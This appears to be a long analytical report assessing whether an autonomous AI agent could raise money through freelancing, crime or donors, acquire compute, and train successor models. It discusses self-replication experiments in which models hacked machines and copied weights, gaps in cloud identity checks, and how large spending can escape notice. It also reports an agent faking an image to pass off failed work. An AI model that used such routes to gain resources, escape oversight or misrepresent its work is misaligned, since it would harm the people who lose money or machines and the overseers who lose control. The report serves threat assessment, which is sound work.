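Magic, a start-up that wants to automate AI research, makes the boldest claim about efficiency, reporting that its pretraining method is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models. One of its models cost about $0.5 million to pretrain and, by Magic's measurements, matches the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which took roughly 50 times as much compute. A larger model, from the $4 million run mentioned above, predicts text better than any publicly downloadable pretrained model.

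Magic measures each model by how well it predicts material that was not in Magic's own training data: private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to maths problems. It then fits a curve to its own runs and calculates how much compute its method would need to match a rival model. The saving depends on the material. Against Nemotron 3 Ultra, it is 47-fold on private code and 15-fold on maths. The headline figure is lower than most of these because rivals have improved too. On private code, Magic's method is 31 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, but Kimi K3 improved on Kimi K2's efficiency about 2.5-fold, which reduces Magic's advantage to about 12-fold.

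Some of the saving probably comes from giving low priority to knowledge the model doesn't need. Magic did this with local news, sport and facts about notable people. An outsider training a model to do AI research could do the same and lose little.

To check that better prediction makes a more useful model, Magic also briefly trained its larger model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model then solved 72% of 400 competition maths problems that Magic had kept private, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 75% for Kimi K3 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. This result is impressive because Magic's model had probably received far less reinforcement learning than the others, but it is only one test, in a subject where computers can check the answers.

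As with Ripple, the last run cost less than the work leading up to it. Magic began this work in late 2024, when its method was less than a fifth as efficient as the one DeepSeek later used for V4 Pro. Since then it has combined dozens of changes, testing each by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute. It did a run at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and a full-scale run every few months. The four generations of full-scale runs total about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $20 million at the latest run's price per FLOP. Like Ricursive, Magic found that many changes that help tiny models don't help large ones.

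Other outsiders can't necessarily achieve the same saving, because Magic described how it tested its changes but not what most of them were, and it had not released the model. Frontier labs don't publish their own savings, so one of them may already have found the same ones. If so, Magic has caught up with the labs' methods but remains far behind on chips.

### A model that an AI research system helped to build

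Recursive Superintelligence is closer than the others to attempting recursive self-improvement directly. Its first model, Flint, came out in October 2026 with open weights. It has 40 billion parameters, uses 2.5 billion of them per token, and runs on a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes how a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months, with help from an automated research system called the Eureka Machine, which proposes ideas, implements and tests them, and uses the results to decide what to try next.

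The Eureka Machine worked on the training data, the training methods, the design of the model and the software that runs it. For example, it started from a design with 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them used per token, and tried others before arriving at the one Flint uses. It also found a way to store the finished model's weights in fewer bits. Training the compressed model to imitate the original took nearly half as many steps as with Recursive's usual method, and the result scored within 0.7 points of the original.

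Flint leads mixture-of-experts models of under 50 billion weights on benchmarks that Recursive ran itself. Nvidia provides some outside evidence for the speed gains. It found that the system's custom code made Flint 55% faster on one Nvidia machine, according to *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026). Recursive gives no cost for Flint. It advises users to split complex tasks into smaller ones and give explicit instructions, and a model that needs this much guidance would be of little use for running a research programme.

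Recursive's stated aim is "a research process that improves with each model it produces", which is close to the definition of recursive self-improvement. Flint is the first model from that process, so there is no later model to compare it with yet. Magic has been through several rounds of new weights on a budget far below Reflection AI's $1.8 billion a year. Such a series could refute the claim that self-improvement needs a frontier lab, but Magic credits its own team with the improvements and does not suggest that each model helped to design the next. Mirendil had two larger models in training in October, one 80% complete and the other 19%. It would be a better test if the agents that build its later models run on its earlier ones.

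### What the start-ups did not have to pay for

All these budgets leave out work that others had already done and given away. Ricursive used open-source software and research from the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia, Prime Intellect and RadixArk. Its design and training methods include techniques from papers by OpenAI, Microsoft and others. Mirendil chose not to reuse any existing pretraining code, but it built on two general-purpose libraries, PyTorch and JAX, and its agents used popular open-source projects as examples.

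Outsiders can download much of the know-how as well. Prime Intellect released *INTELLECT-3*, a model with more than 100 billion weights, along with the training software, data, practice tasks and evaluations. The open project Marin trained a model with 32 billion weights by scaling up its recipe for one with 8 billion, using a data mix based largely on a public Nvidia dataset. Most of the recipe worked at the larger size, but training became unstable partway through the run, and Marin also published an account of how it fixed the problem.

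These savings make it cheap to reproduce older capabilities. *Speedrunning GPT3* describes a model of 4 billion weights that comes close to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, on multiple-choice tests. The main training run cost between $5,600 and $10,000, and the team used only known methods and public data.

A team can waste its training budget even when the knowledge it needs is free. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a typical case in which someone gets 100 H100s for three months, chooses a model size arbitrarily, trains on whatever data is available, and ends up with a model that nobody uses. At $2 per GPU-hour, those chips would cost about $430,000. Experienced staff are worth paying for largely because they avoid such mistakes, and their judgement is hard to get from published material. *TasteVal* suggests that AI agents may be starting to supply some of that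 judgement, but at Mirendil it still came from a person.

An AI acting alone could build on the code, papers, data and open weights as easily as a start-up could, but it would lack the investors and the experienced researcher. It would probably also have to do its research with an open-weight model, whereas Mirendil's agents seem to have run at least partly on commercial models, since its budget included usage fees.

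### Substitutes for the labs' data

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, but Ricursive decided not to buy any for post-training. It wrote software to generate and filter its own examples and built simulated tasks for the model to practise on. It matched the tasks' difficulty to the model's ability, adding harder ones as the model improved. Ripple reached its TerminalBench score after 1.4 million practice attempts, about a seventieth as many as Beam needed.

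Mirendil shows that a developer can pretrain a model without purchased or synthetic data, at least for code. Its training data came from public web pages, public datasets and open-source code on GitHub, and it did not distil from any other model. Code is a favourable case because programmers publish so much of it.

When public text runs short, developers can make more training data by rephrasing what they have. In a talk at a conference run by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Singh described using web-scale synthetic data, mostly rephrased text, for a model called Trinity Large. In rephrasing, another model rewrites a document in several ways, and the new model trains on all the versions. Because the information repeats but the wording changes, the new model has more chances to learn the content and is less likely to memorise the phrasing.

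Rephrasing a document ten times adds no new facts. A model trained on unfiltered output from other models can also lose the rarer parts of what people write, and quality can collapse over several generations. An AI that trained each successor on the previous model's text would be especially vulnerable to this. It would need fresh human text or a reliable way to discard bad examples, and such checks are scarce outside mathematics and code.

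Distillation works well for catching up to an existing model. Flint's compressed version recovered nearly all of the original's ability by imitating it. To surpass its teacher, a model needs to try things and find out what works, and for research on large models that means paying for experiments.

An outsider also can't easily synthesise a record of what real users want. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, specialised its Composer model around how its customers use the product, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. An AI whose only purpose is to improve itself may not need such a record, because it would be its own user and could log its own failures.

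### How far behind the best open models are

A start-up's success on its own benchmark is weak evidence of how close it is to the frontier. The Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scores models from different years on one scale. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the index to work out how long ago a public proprietary model first matched each leading open-weight model's score.

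On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

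Raschka's figures don't suggest that the gap is steadily closing or widening. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives similar results, citing an average of four months from Epoch AI and calculating 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. A gap of 4.4 months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. By that measure open models are catching up, because their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

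Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging several years of progress by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects what mattered when its makers designed it. They say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly. If they are right, the practical gap in 2025 was much wider than 130 days and has narrowed a great deal since. There is also a hidden gap, because the labs finish models before releasing them and never release some of them.

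The gap is small given how much the labs spend. If capability depended only on a developer's own compute, and the leader's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, a developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute would be more than two years behind. Moonshot does not publish its spending, but a lag of three months suggests that followers save a great deal by using other people's discoveries, and perhaps by distilling from the leaders' models. Those savings depend on having a leader to follow, so they would shrink as an outsider approached the frontier.

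Amazon and Moonshot are not small outsiders. The gap of three to six months shows how good a model an outsider can download, but it is much weaker evidence of how good a model an outsider could train.

### Starting from a download

Many developers skip pretraining by building on an existing open-weight model. The start-up DeepReinforce built its Ornith-1.0 coding models on Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Willison (2026), in *Ornith-1.0*, reports that they lead open models of similar size on coding tests, and that the Gemma and Qwen licences seem to allow building on those models. Cursor made Composer by further training an open-weight model, so that it could get a useful product to customers quickly.

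Further training of an existing model can cost very little. Nous Research trained NousCoder-14B on 24,000 programming problems, using 48 B200 GPUs for about four days. Developments Today's *A Transparent Challenger in the Coding Model Arms Race* reports a gain of 7 percentage points over the model it started from. At the $2.90 per GPU-hour that Vergnes paid, the training would cost about $13,000, roughly one five-hundredth of the cost of Ripple's final pretraining run.

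An outsider who wants one capable model can therefore download one instead of pretraining it. The downloaded model may even have abilities that its developer failed to bring out. In Magic's tests, the pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra was clearly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting worked solutions to maths problems, but the finished Nemotron solved only 27% of Magic's competition problems, while DeepSeek solved 65%. Magic suspects that Nemotron's post-training was weak. If so, somebody with a modest budget could post-train the same weights to perform much better.

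It is less clear that an outsider could keep improving a model this way. Results from two of Magic's models suggest that pretraining still matters. Both used the same method, but after reinforcement learning, the one with ten times the pretraining compute solved 72% of the maths problems and the other solved 31%. The first model may also have had more reinforcement learning, so pretraining might not explain the whole difference. But a system that could only retrain the same downloaded weights would probably reach a point where further gains required new weights.

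It could then wait and download a better model. This would be cheap and, if past trends hold, would keep the outsider within a few months of the frontier, but most of the improvement would come from whoever did the pretraining. It would also work only while developers kept releasing their weights. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 the American government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Thinking Machines Lab said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it would hold back the model's weights until outside safety testers had finished. If developers stopped releasing weights, outsiders would keep the models they had already downloaded, but they would need something like Ricursive's $32 million to get a better one.

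## Whether an AI agent could obtain enough money

The full cost of developing Ripple-65B was $32 million. A start-up can ask investors for that much, but an AI acting on its own would have to earn it, steal it or find somebody willing to give it. An agent needs far less to keep running. It only has to meet the break-even condition described earlier, and Qu and colleagues mention a system that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $8,760 a year. Retraining an existing model can cost little more than that, while training new weights costs hundreds or thousands of times as much.

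Suppose an agent earns $100 a day after running costs. The table shows how long it would take to save for each purchase, alone or as one of 1,000 such agents that pool their money.

| What the money buys | Price | One agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the scale of NousCoder-14B | $13,000 | 130 days | About 3 hours |
| One pretraining run of 10^24 FLOP | $2.2 million | 60 years | 22 days |
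| A whole project like Ripple-65B | $32 million | 877 years | 320 days |
| A year of compute at Reflection AI's reported rate | $1.8 billion | 49,000 years | 49 years |

At $100 a day per agent, funding a project like Ripple would take 320,000 agent-days, which is far too long for one agent but less than a year's work for 1,000. The size of the sum therefore doesn't settle whether agents could raise it. The doubtful assumptions are that an agent can earn $100 a day and that the thousandth would earn as much as the first.

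### What agents can do for pay

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether AI agents can do work that people pay for. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the test from 240 real freelance projects, such as drawing floor plans, animating an advertisement, analysing data or building a web application. The projects come from 23 fields and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's short guide to the test, also titled *Remote Labor Index*. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

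In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Import AI (2026) reported a score of 16.1% in July for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on 9 November, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, according to a comparison published by Anthropic and reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers this result alone enough to show that the model can do work that AI could not do before.

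A high score does not guarantee a profit, because an agent pays for its failures as well as its successes:

expected profit per project = success rate × price − cost of the attempt

Scale AI puts the median project value at $200. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total for all 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each attempt. If an attempt costs the full $150, an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time loses an average of $118 per attempt on $200 projects and $55 on $600 projects. An agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time still loses $67 per attempt on $200 projects but makes $98 on $600 projects.

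Agents may therefore have become profitable on this kind of work within the past few months, though only on larger projects. More projects would be worthwhile if each attempt cost less than $150. The calculation also assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The Center for AI Safety's results give some support to this assumption, because agents did no worse on projects that took a professional longer.

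An agent that attempted one average project a day would clear almost exactly the $100 in the example. But 1,000 such agents would need 365,000 projects a year. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) ("Freelance platform data show that it is getting harder to earn money on the side") cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million projects posted in 2025 on Upwork, one of the largest freelance sites. The agents would have to win the equivalent of one in six of those projects, and they would fail on more than half of the ones they won. Clients can leave bad reviews or refuse to pay, so a contractor with that record would soon have trouble finding work.

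An agent might avoid some of this damage by checking its work and delivering only what is good enough, but agents can't yet do this reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it had failed to model properly. Adding a second agent to criticise the first one's work improved the results, but the criticism and revisions also cost money.

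The test leaves out much of what a freelancer does, including finding clients, agreeing on a price and getting paid. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, where they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. Epoch AI also gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

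The best scores also belong to commercial models, and an AI running on its own copy of an open-weight model would probably do worse.

### Agents that run businesses

Running a business tests more of these skills. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, partly because the model handed out discounts and sold some goods below cost.

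Later that year, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly made a profit, but they were still easy to exploit. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away the stock, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, a gain of roughly $20 a day. That is a fifth of the $100 in the example, but having only one vending machine limits sales, and models have improved since.

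Agents that try to support themselves in the real economy have had much less success. The best-known project is Conway, in which the programmer Sigil Wen released an open-source agent called the Automaton. Each copy has its own wallet and is supposed to earn enough to cover its own running costs. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of a February interview, reports that thousands of copies were already running. Wen was buying server credits for them in batches of $1,000, which they used up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards.

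He was vague about what the agents earned, arguing that an agent with a profitable strategy has no more reason to reveal it than a human trader has. That could be true, but he published no accounts, so the interview is evidence only of how fast such agents spend money and of one person's willingness to fund them. He also expects most agents to fail and a few to do very well, as start-ups do. If he is right, the average agent's income matters less than the chance that one agent in a large population earns millions.

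The blog post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife), published in the name of an AI agent, describes an agent with a budget of $30 a day for running its model. It earned only $50, for building a client's bot in its second week. Two publishing platforms then closed its accounts, and a marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids. The post ends by asking readers to buy a $5 collection of essays. The agent kept running because somebody kept paying the $30 a day. The post does not name the model. A stronger one might have won more work, but better writing or programming would not necessarily have kept the accounts open.

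Qu and colleagues cite a more successful case, in which an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If the agent had cost $1 an hour to run, its profit would have been about $32, and at that rate it would need almost eight years to save for a $13,000 retraining run. The $1 figure comes from a different system, so the true profit could have been higher or lower. Qu and colleagues say that researchers lack good benchmarks that measure revenue and running costs together, which makes reports like this hard to interpret.

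Humans helped in each of these cases. Wen paid for the servers, Andon Labs' employees stocked the shelves, and somebody covered the blogging agent's losses. A company that uses agents can treat this help as an ordinary expense, but premise 3 is about what an AI could acquire unaided. None of these cases shows an agent making a steady profit over several months with no person providing money, accounts or labour.

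### What competition does to the margin

In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball predicts that competition will reduce online gig work to "subsistence". If he is right, any agents that learn to earn $100 a day will not keep earning that much.

A small fall in price can remove a large part of the profit. Suppose an agent sells $130 of work a day and spends $30 on running costs. If the price of its work halves, its daily profit falls from $100 to $35, and the 1,000 agents need two and a half years to save $32 million instead of 320 days. If each agent's revenue falls to $31 a day, they need 88 years. Cheaper computing would reduce the agents' costs, but it would also reduce costs for their competitors, who could then cut their prices again.

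Those competitors include the clients themselves. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on a difficult programming test at one of its higher settings. A client who can get an attempt for that price has little reason to pay an agent $200 to use the same model, unless the agent adds something, such as knowledge of how to break up a large job or a willingness to take responsibility for the result. An agent also has to control its own spending, because at the model's maximum setting the cost rose to $44.70 per task and the score was lower than at a cheaper setting.

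The freelance market already shows signs of this pressure. According to Huxiu, Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the median project in the Remote Labor Index. In the first half of the year, the number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. In the first quarter, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative work rose by 90% from a year earlier while the average income per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total spending in that category rose by about 65%.

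An agent with no track record might find it easier to enter the freelance market than a newcomer would have a few years ago. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, a freelancer's education, work history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the fields most exposed to AI. The hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. This helps an agent that has no credentials and can work for very little, but it also reduces what the agent can charge.

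Larger projects may leave more room for profit. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours than others. However, Huxiu reports that nearly half of the AI-related IT projects on Upwork require expert-level experience. It describes a senior marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients at a 20% higher hourly rate. Huxiu attributes such gains to taking responsibility for complicated results, and clients might not trust an agent with no legal identity to do that.

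I think Ball is probably right about routine work, where anyone can rent a similar model. But competition takes time to remove profits, so an agent that found a good line of business early might save a useful amount first. A few weeks of high margins could pay for some retraining. For a project like Ripple, however, 1,000 agents would need 320 days, which gives competitors much longer to respond.

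### What crime could bring in

Crime could pay better than freelance work. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims paid about $814 million that year, and that thieves stole more than $3.4 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025. A project like Ripple would cost about 4% of the 2024 ransom payments, or 1% of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025.

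The totals are a poor guide to what a newcomer could take, even if the share needed is small. The FBI's figure measures what victims lost, and many criminals and middlemen divide the proceeds. A few very large crimes can also dominate the total. The theft from the exchange Bybit accounted for about $1.5 billion of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, and the FBI attributed it to North Korea, whose hackers have years of experience and government backing. The totals also do not necessarily grow when more criminals arrive. Ransom payments fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, as more victims refused to pay.

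Anthropic published a more direct test in December 2025. Its researchers tested how much money AI agents could take from copies of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. The agents took a simulated $4.6 million from contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended.

Those contracts were known to have flaws and to have held money worth stealing. The researchers also tested 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all, and running OpenAI's GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476. That leaves a profit of $218, or about eight cents per contract.

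A year later the profit would probably be larger. The researchers estimated that simulated takings from the recent thefts had been doubling every 1.3 months, and the models have improved a great deal since. But contract owners can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. The first agent to get a new ability might make a lot of money quickly, while later ones would find less to take. A single successful theft could pay for a training run that would take thousands of agent-days of freelance work to fund.

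An AI agent that stole money would also have to keep it. When victims report a fraudulent transfer quickly, the FBI can ask banks to freeze the money. In 2024 it froze about $560 million of the $850 million at stake in such cases. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, but most blockchains keep a permanent public record of payments, which investigators can follow for years. In 2021 the US Department of Justice recovered about $2.3 million of the $4.4 million that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to ransomware criminals.

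Investigators can trace stolen money without recovering it. Two months after the Bybit theft, the exchange's chief executive said investigators could still trace more than two-thirds of the money but less than 4% had been frozen. An AI with North Korea's abilities might keep most of what it stole. A less capable one would probably have to steal much more than $32 million to have that much to spend, and more people would look for the money after a larger theft.

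### People who would pay

Somebody could give an AI the money, so it would not have to earn or steal it. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that people have told him they intend to release self-sovereign agents. Some of them think of it as performance art, and others are convinced that computation can never be unsafe. Their intentions are weak evidence of what they will do, and releasing an agent costs much less than paying for its training. But many wealthy people could afford $32 million, and 1,000 supporters could raise it by giving $32,000 each.

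People have already given money to an AI because they found it interesting. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. Strangers later created a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts and sent it some of the coins, and its holdings were soon worth more than $1 million. The chatbot gained far more this way than any of the self-supporting agents described above is known to have earned from its work. However, its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet, and a holding of a new cryptocurrency can lose most of its value if the owner tries to sell it all.

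Other backers might expect a return. Investors gave Mirendil $1.2 billion for research into AI that improves AI, but Mirendil is a company with experienced founders whom they can question and sue. An agent with a record of profitable work might persuade somebody to back it on similar terms.

An AI with such a backer no longer has to raise the money itself, but it also hasn't acquired its resources unaided. The project becomes a human-run effort outside the frontier labs, at least while the backer controls the funds. A backer who pays monthly can stop if the results disappoint or the agent does something alarming. Paying the full amount upfront gives up that control, and the agent then has to find someone who will sell it the computers.

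## Whether an AI agent could turn money into computers and keep them

An agent with money could rent computers, buy them, or take over someone else's. The difficulty depends on how it would use them. Running a model takes very few machines. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran capable open-weight models on one or two chips that rent for a few dollars an hour. Pretraining a new model takes hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks.

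| Job | Chips | Time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | As long as the agent runs | $1–2 an hour |
| Running Qwen3.5-122B | 2 H100s | As long as the agent runs | $5–8 an hour |
| Retraining on the scale of NousCoder-14B | 48 B200s | 4 days | $13,000 |
| One pretraining run of 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 47 days | $2.2 million |
| Ripple-65B's final pretraining run | 1,500 H100s | 90 days | $6.6 million |

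Most of the evidence about AI agents and computers concerns the first two rows. An agent that can get one suitable machine can keep running, but it needs about a thousand of them to train a successor.

### Renting

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published RepliBench, a benchmark that tests the skills a model would need to set up working copies of itself without help. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining money, compute and a model's weights, installing the model on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine. On 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent a machine from a cloud company, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. Allowing ten attempts may also overstate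 how well a model would do on identity checks, since a real seller might block a customer after one or two failures.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 tests over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They did best on simplified versions of the early steps, getting money and compute, and worst on installing a copy and keeping access. AISI thought real-world success was unlikely at that point, because a model would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with an independent 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. These results are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better.

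The law does less than one might expect to stop an AI from renting computers. Banks in most large economies must by law identify their customers, but American law has been much looser about cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the rule it brought into force on 19 November 2026 is narrower.

That rule comes from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. Since 2009 BIS had held that those controls did not cover computing power supplied over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or parent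 company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, in one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 25% utilisation, that many chips would complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two months. The rule therefore allows even the companies it targets to do a training run of useful size.

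According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It was not written with autonomous AI in mind. It does give large sellers a reason to find out who owns their customers, and an AI with no headquarters would be hard to classify. But a seller that satisfied itself that a customer had no link to an embargoed country would have complied, whether or not a person was making the customer's decisions.

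Paying for computers is a separate problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can create cryptocurrency accounts and transfer funds without identification. An agent could therefore hold money without a bank, and the survey lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining crypto with AI. It also finds that cryptocurrency is not widely used for payments, so an agent would still have to find a seller that accepted it, or exchange it for ordinary money through a company that has its own duty to check customers.

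People who think an AI could manage this reply that small rentals require little identification. That is convincing if the goal is only to keep an agent running. Renting one A100 costs $24 to $48 a day, and sellers have little reason to investigate a customer who spends so little. The reply is also plausible for light retraining, because the $13,000 it costs is an ordinary cloud bill for a small company.

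It is much weaker for pretraining. A thousand H100s at $2 an hour each cost $48,000 a day, and a buyer usually has to negotiate for a cluster of that size. Large clusters are scarce, and sellers prefer customers who will commit for a year or more. A thousand chips rented one at a time would substitute for a cluster only if the agent could train over ordinary internet connections.

### Whether anyone would notice

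A theft from METR is evidence that a useful amount of spending can escape attention, which people who think self-improvement needs a frontier lab dispute. In March 2026, attackers stole METR's key to an AI company's public models. They used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. That is nearly $29,000 a day, enough to rent about 600 H100s at $2 an hour each.

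METR gives several reasons for missing the theft for so long. Its evaluations use models heavily and often produce spurious errors, so its staff were used to seeing strange activity. Its dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the developer was rejecting. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no alarming bill, and there was no way at the time to set a spending limit on the key. Even an organisation that studies dangerous AI could overlook the theft of a large sum because the activity looked like normal work.

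The theft is weaker evidence about training. METR attributes it to outside attackers, not to an AI agent in its evaluations. The credits paid for answers from existing models, which could help with research but would not provide chips for training new ones. The attackers also lost access once METR found the source and cancelled the key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and expanded its monitoring.

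An agent that paid for its computers might attract less attention than one that stole access to them, because there would be no victim to complain. Cloud companies monitor mainly for fraud, attacks on other people and unpaid bills, and a training run for a paying customer is none of these. The company could see how many chips the customer was using but might have no reason to ask whether the customer was human.

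### Buying

An agent that owned its chips would not depend on cloud companies, but buying them would involve many other people and cost far more than renting. At about $30,000 each, a thousand H100s would cost $30 million, roughly 14 times the rent for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The agent could reuse them for later runs, but it would first have to save a sum close to the development budget of Ripple-65B.

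The agent would also need somewhere to put the servers. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 125 of them need around 1.3 megawatts before cooling, about as much as a thousand American homes. Someone would have to lease a suitable building, arrange the electricity supply, install the servers and replace failed parts. The agent could pay contractors for this work, but a landlord or power company would want a legal person to hold responsible.

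The November rule also makes chips harder to deliver. Besides limiting remote access, it restores licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to many countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster. Some American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt, but the exporter must still report the transaction. No AI is publicly known to have bought its own chips. A company that bought and housed chips for an agent would face much the same costs and delays as any small developer.

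### Taking over other people's machines

An agent that broke into computers would not need to pay for them or identify itself. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether current models can break into a computer and install a working copy of a model on it. Each agent received a single instruction to break into a named machine, copy the model there with its scaffold, and start it. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

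The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B. The table shows how far some of the models got, leaving out attempts where they refused the task.

| Model | Took control of the machine | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
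| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The hardest part usually came after breaking in. Claude Opus 4 took control of the machine every time but usually failed to transfer the weights, and Opus 4.5 usually failed to get the copy to respond. The larger Qwen model failed most often when it handed the copying to a second agent. It took control in 30 of 47 attempts, but the second agent found the model's files in only 12. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to transfers that took too long or agents that ran out of room in their working memory, both of which better scaffolds could reduce. Success rates rose quickly between model generations, from zero for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.

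Refusals greatly affect these figures. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all its attempts. But refusals depended on how the researchers described the task, and anyone with a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

The copies could also make further copies, though less reliably. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts on the second machine and 6% on the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

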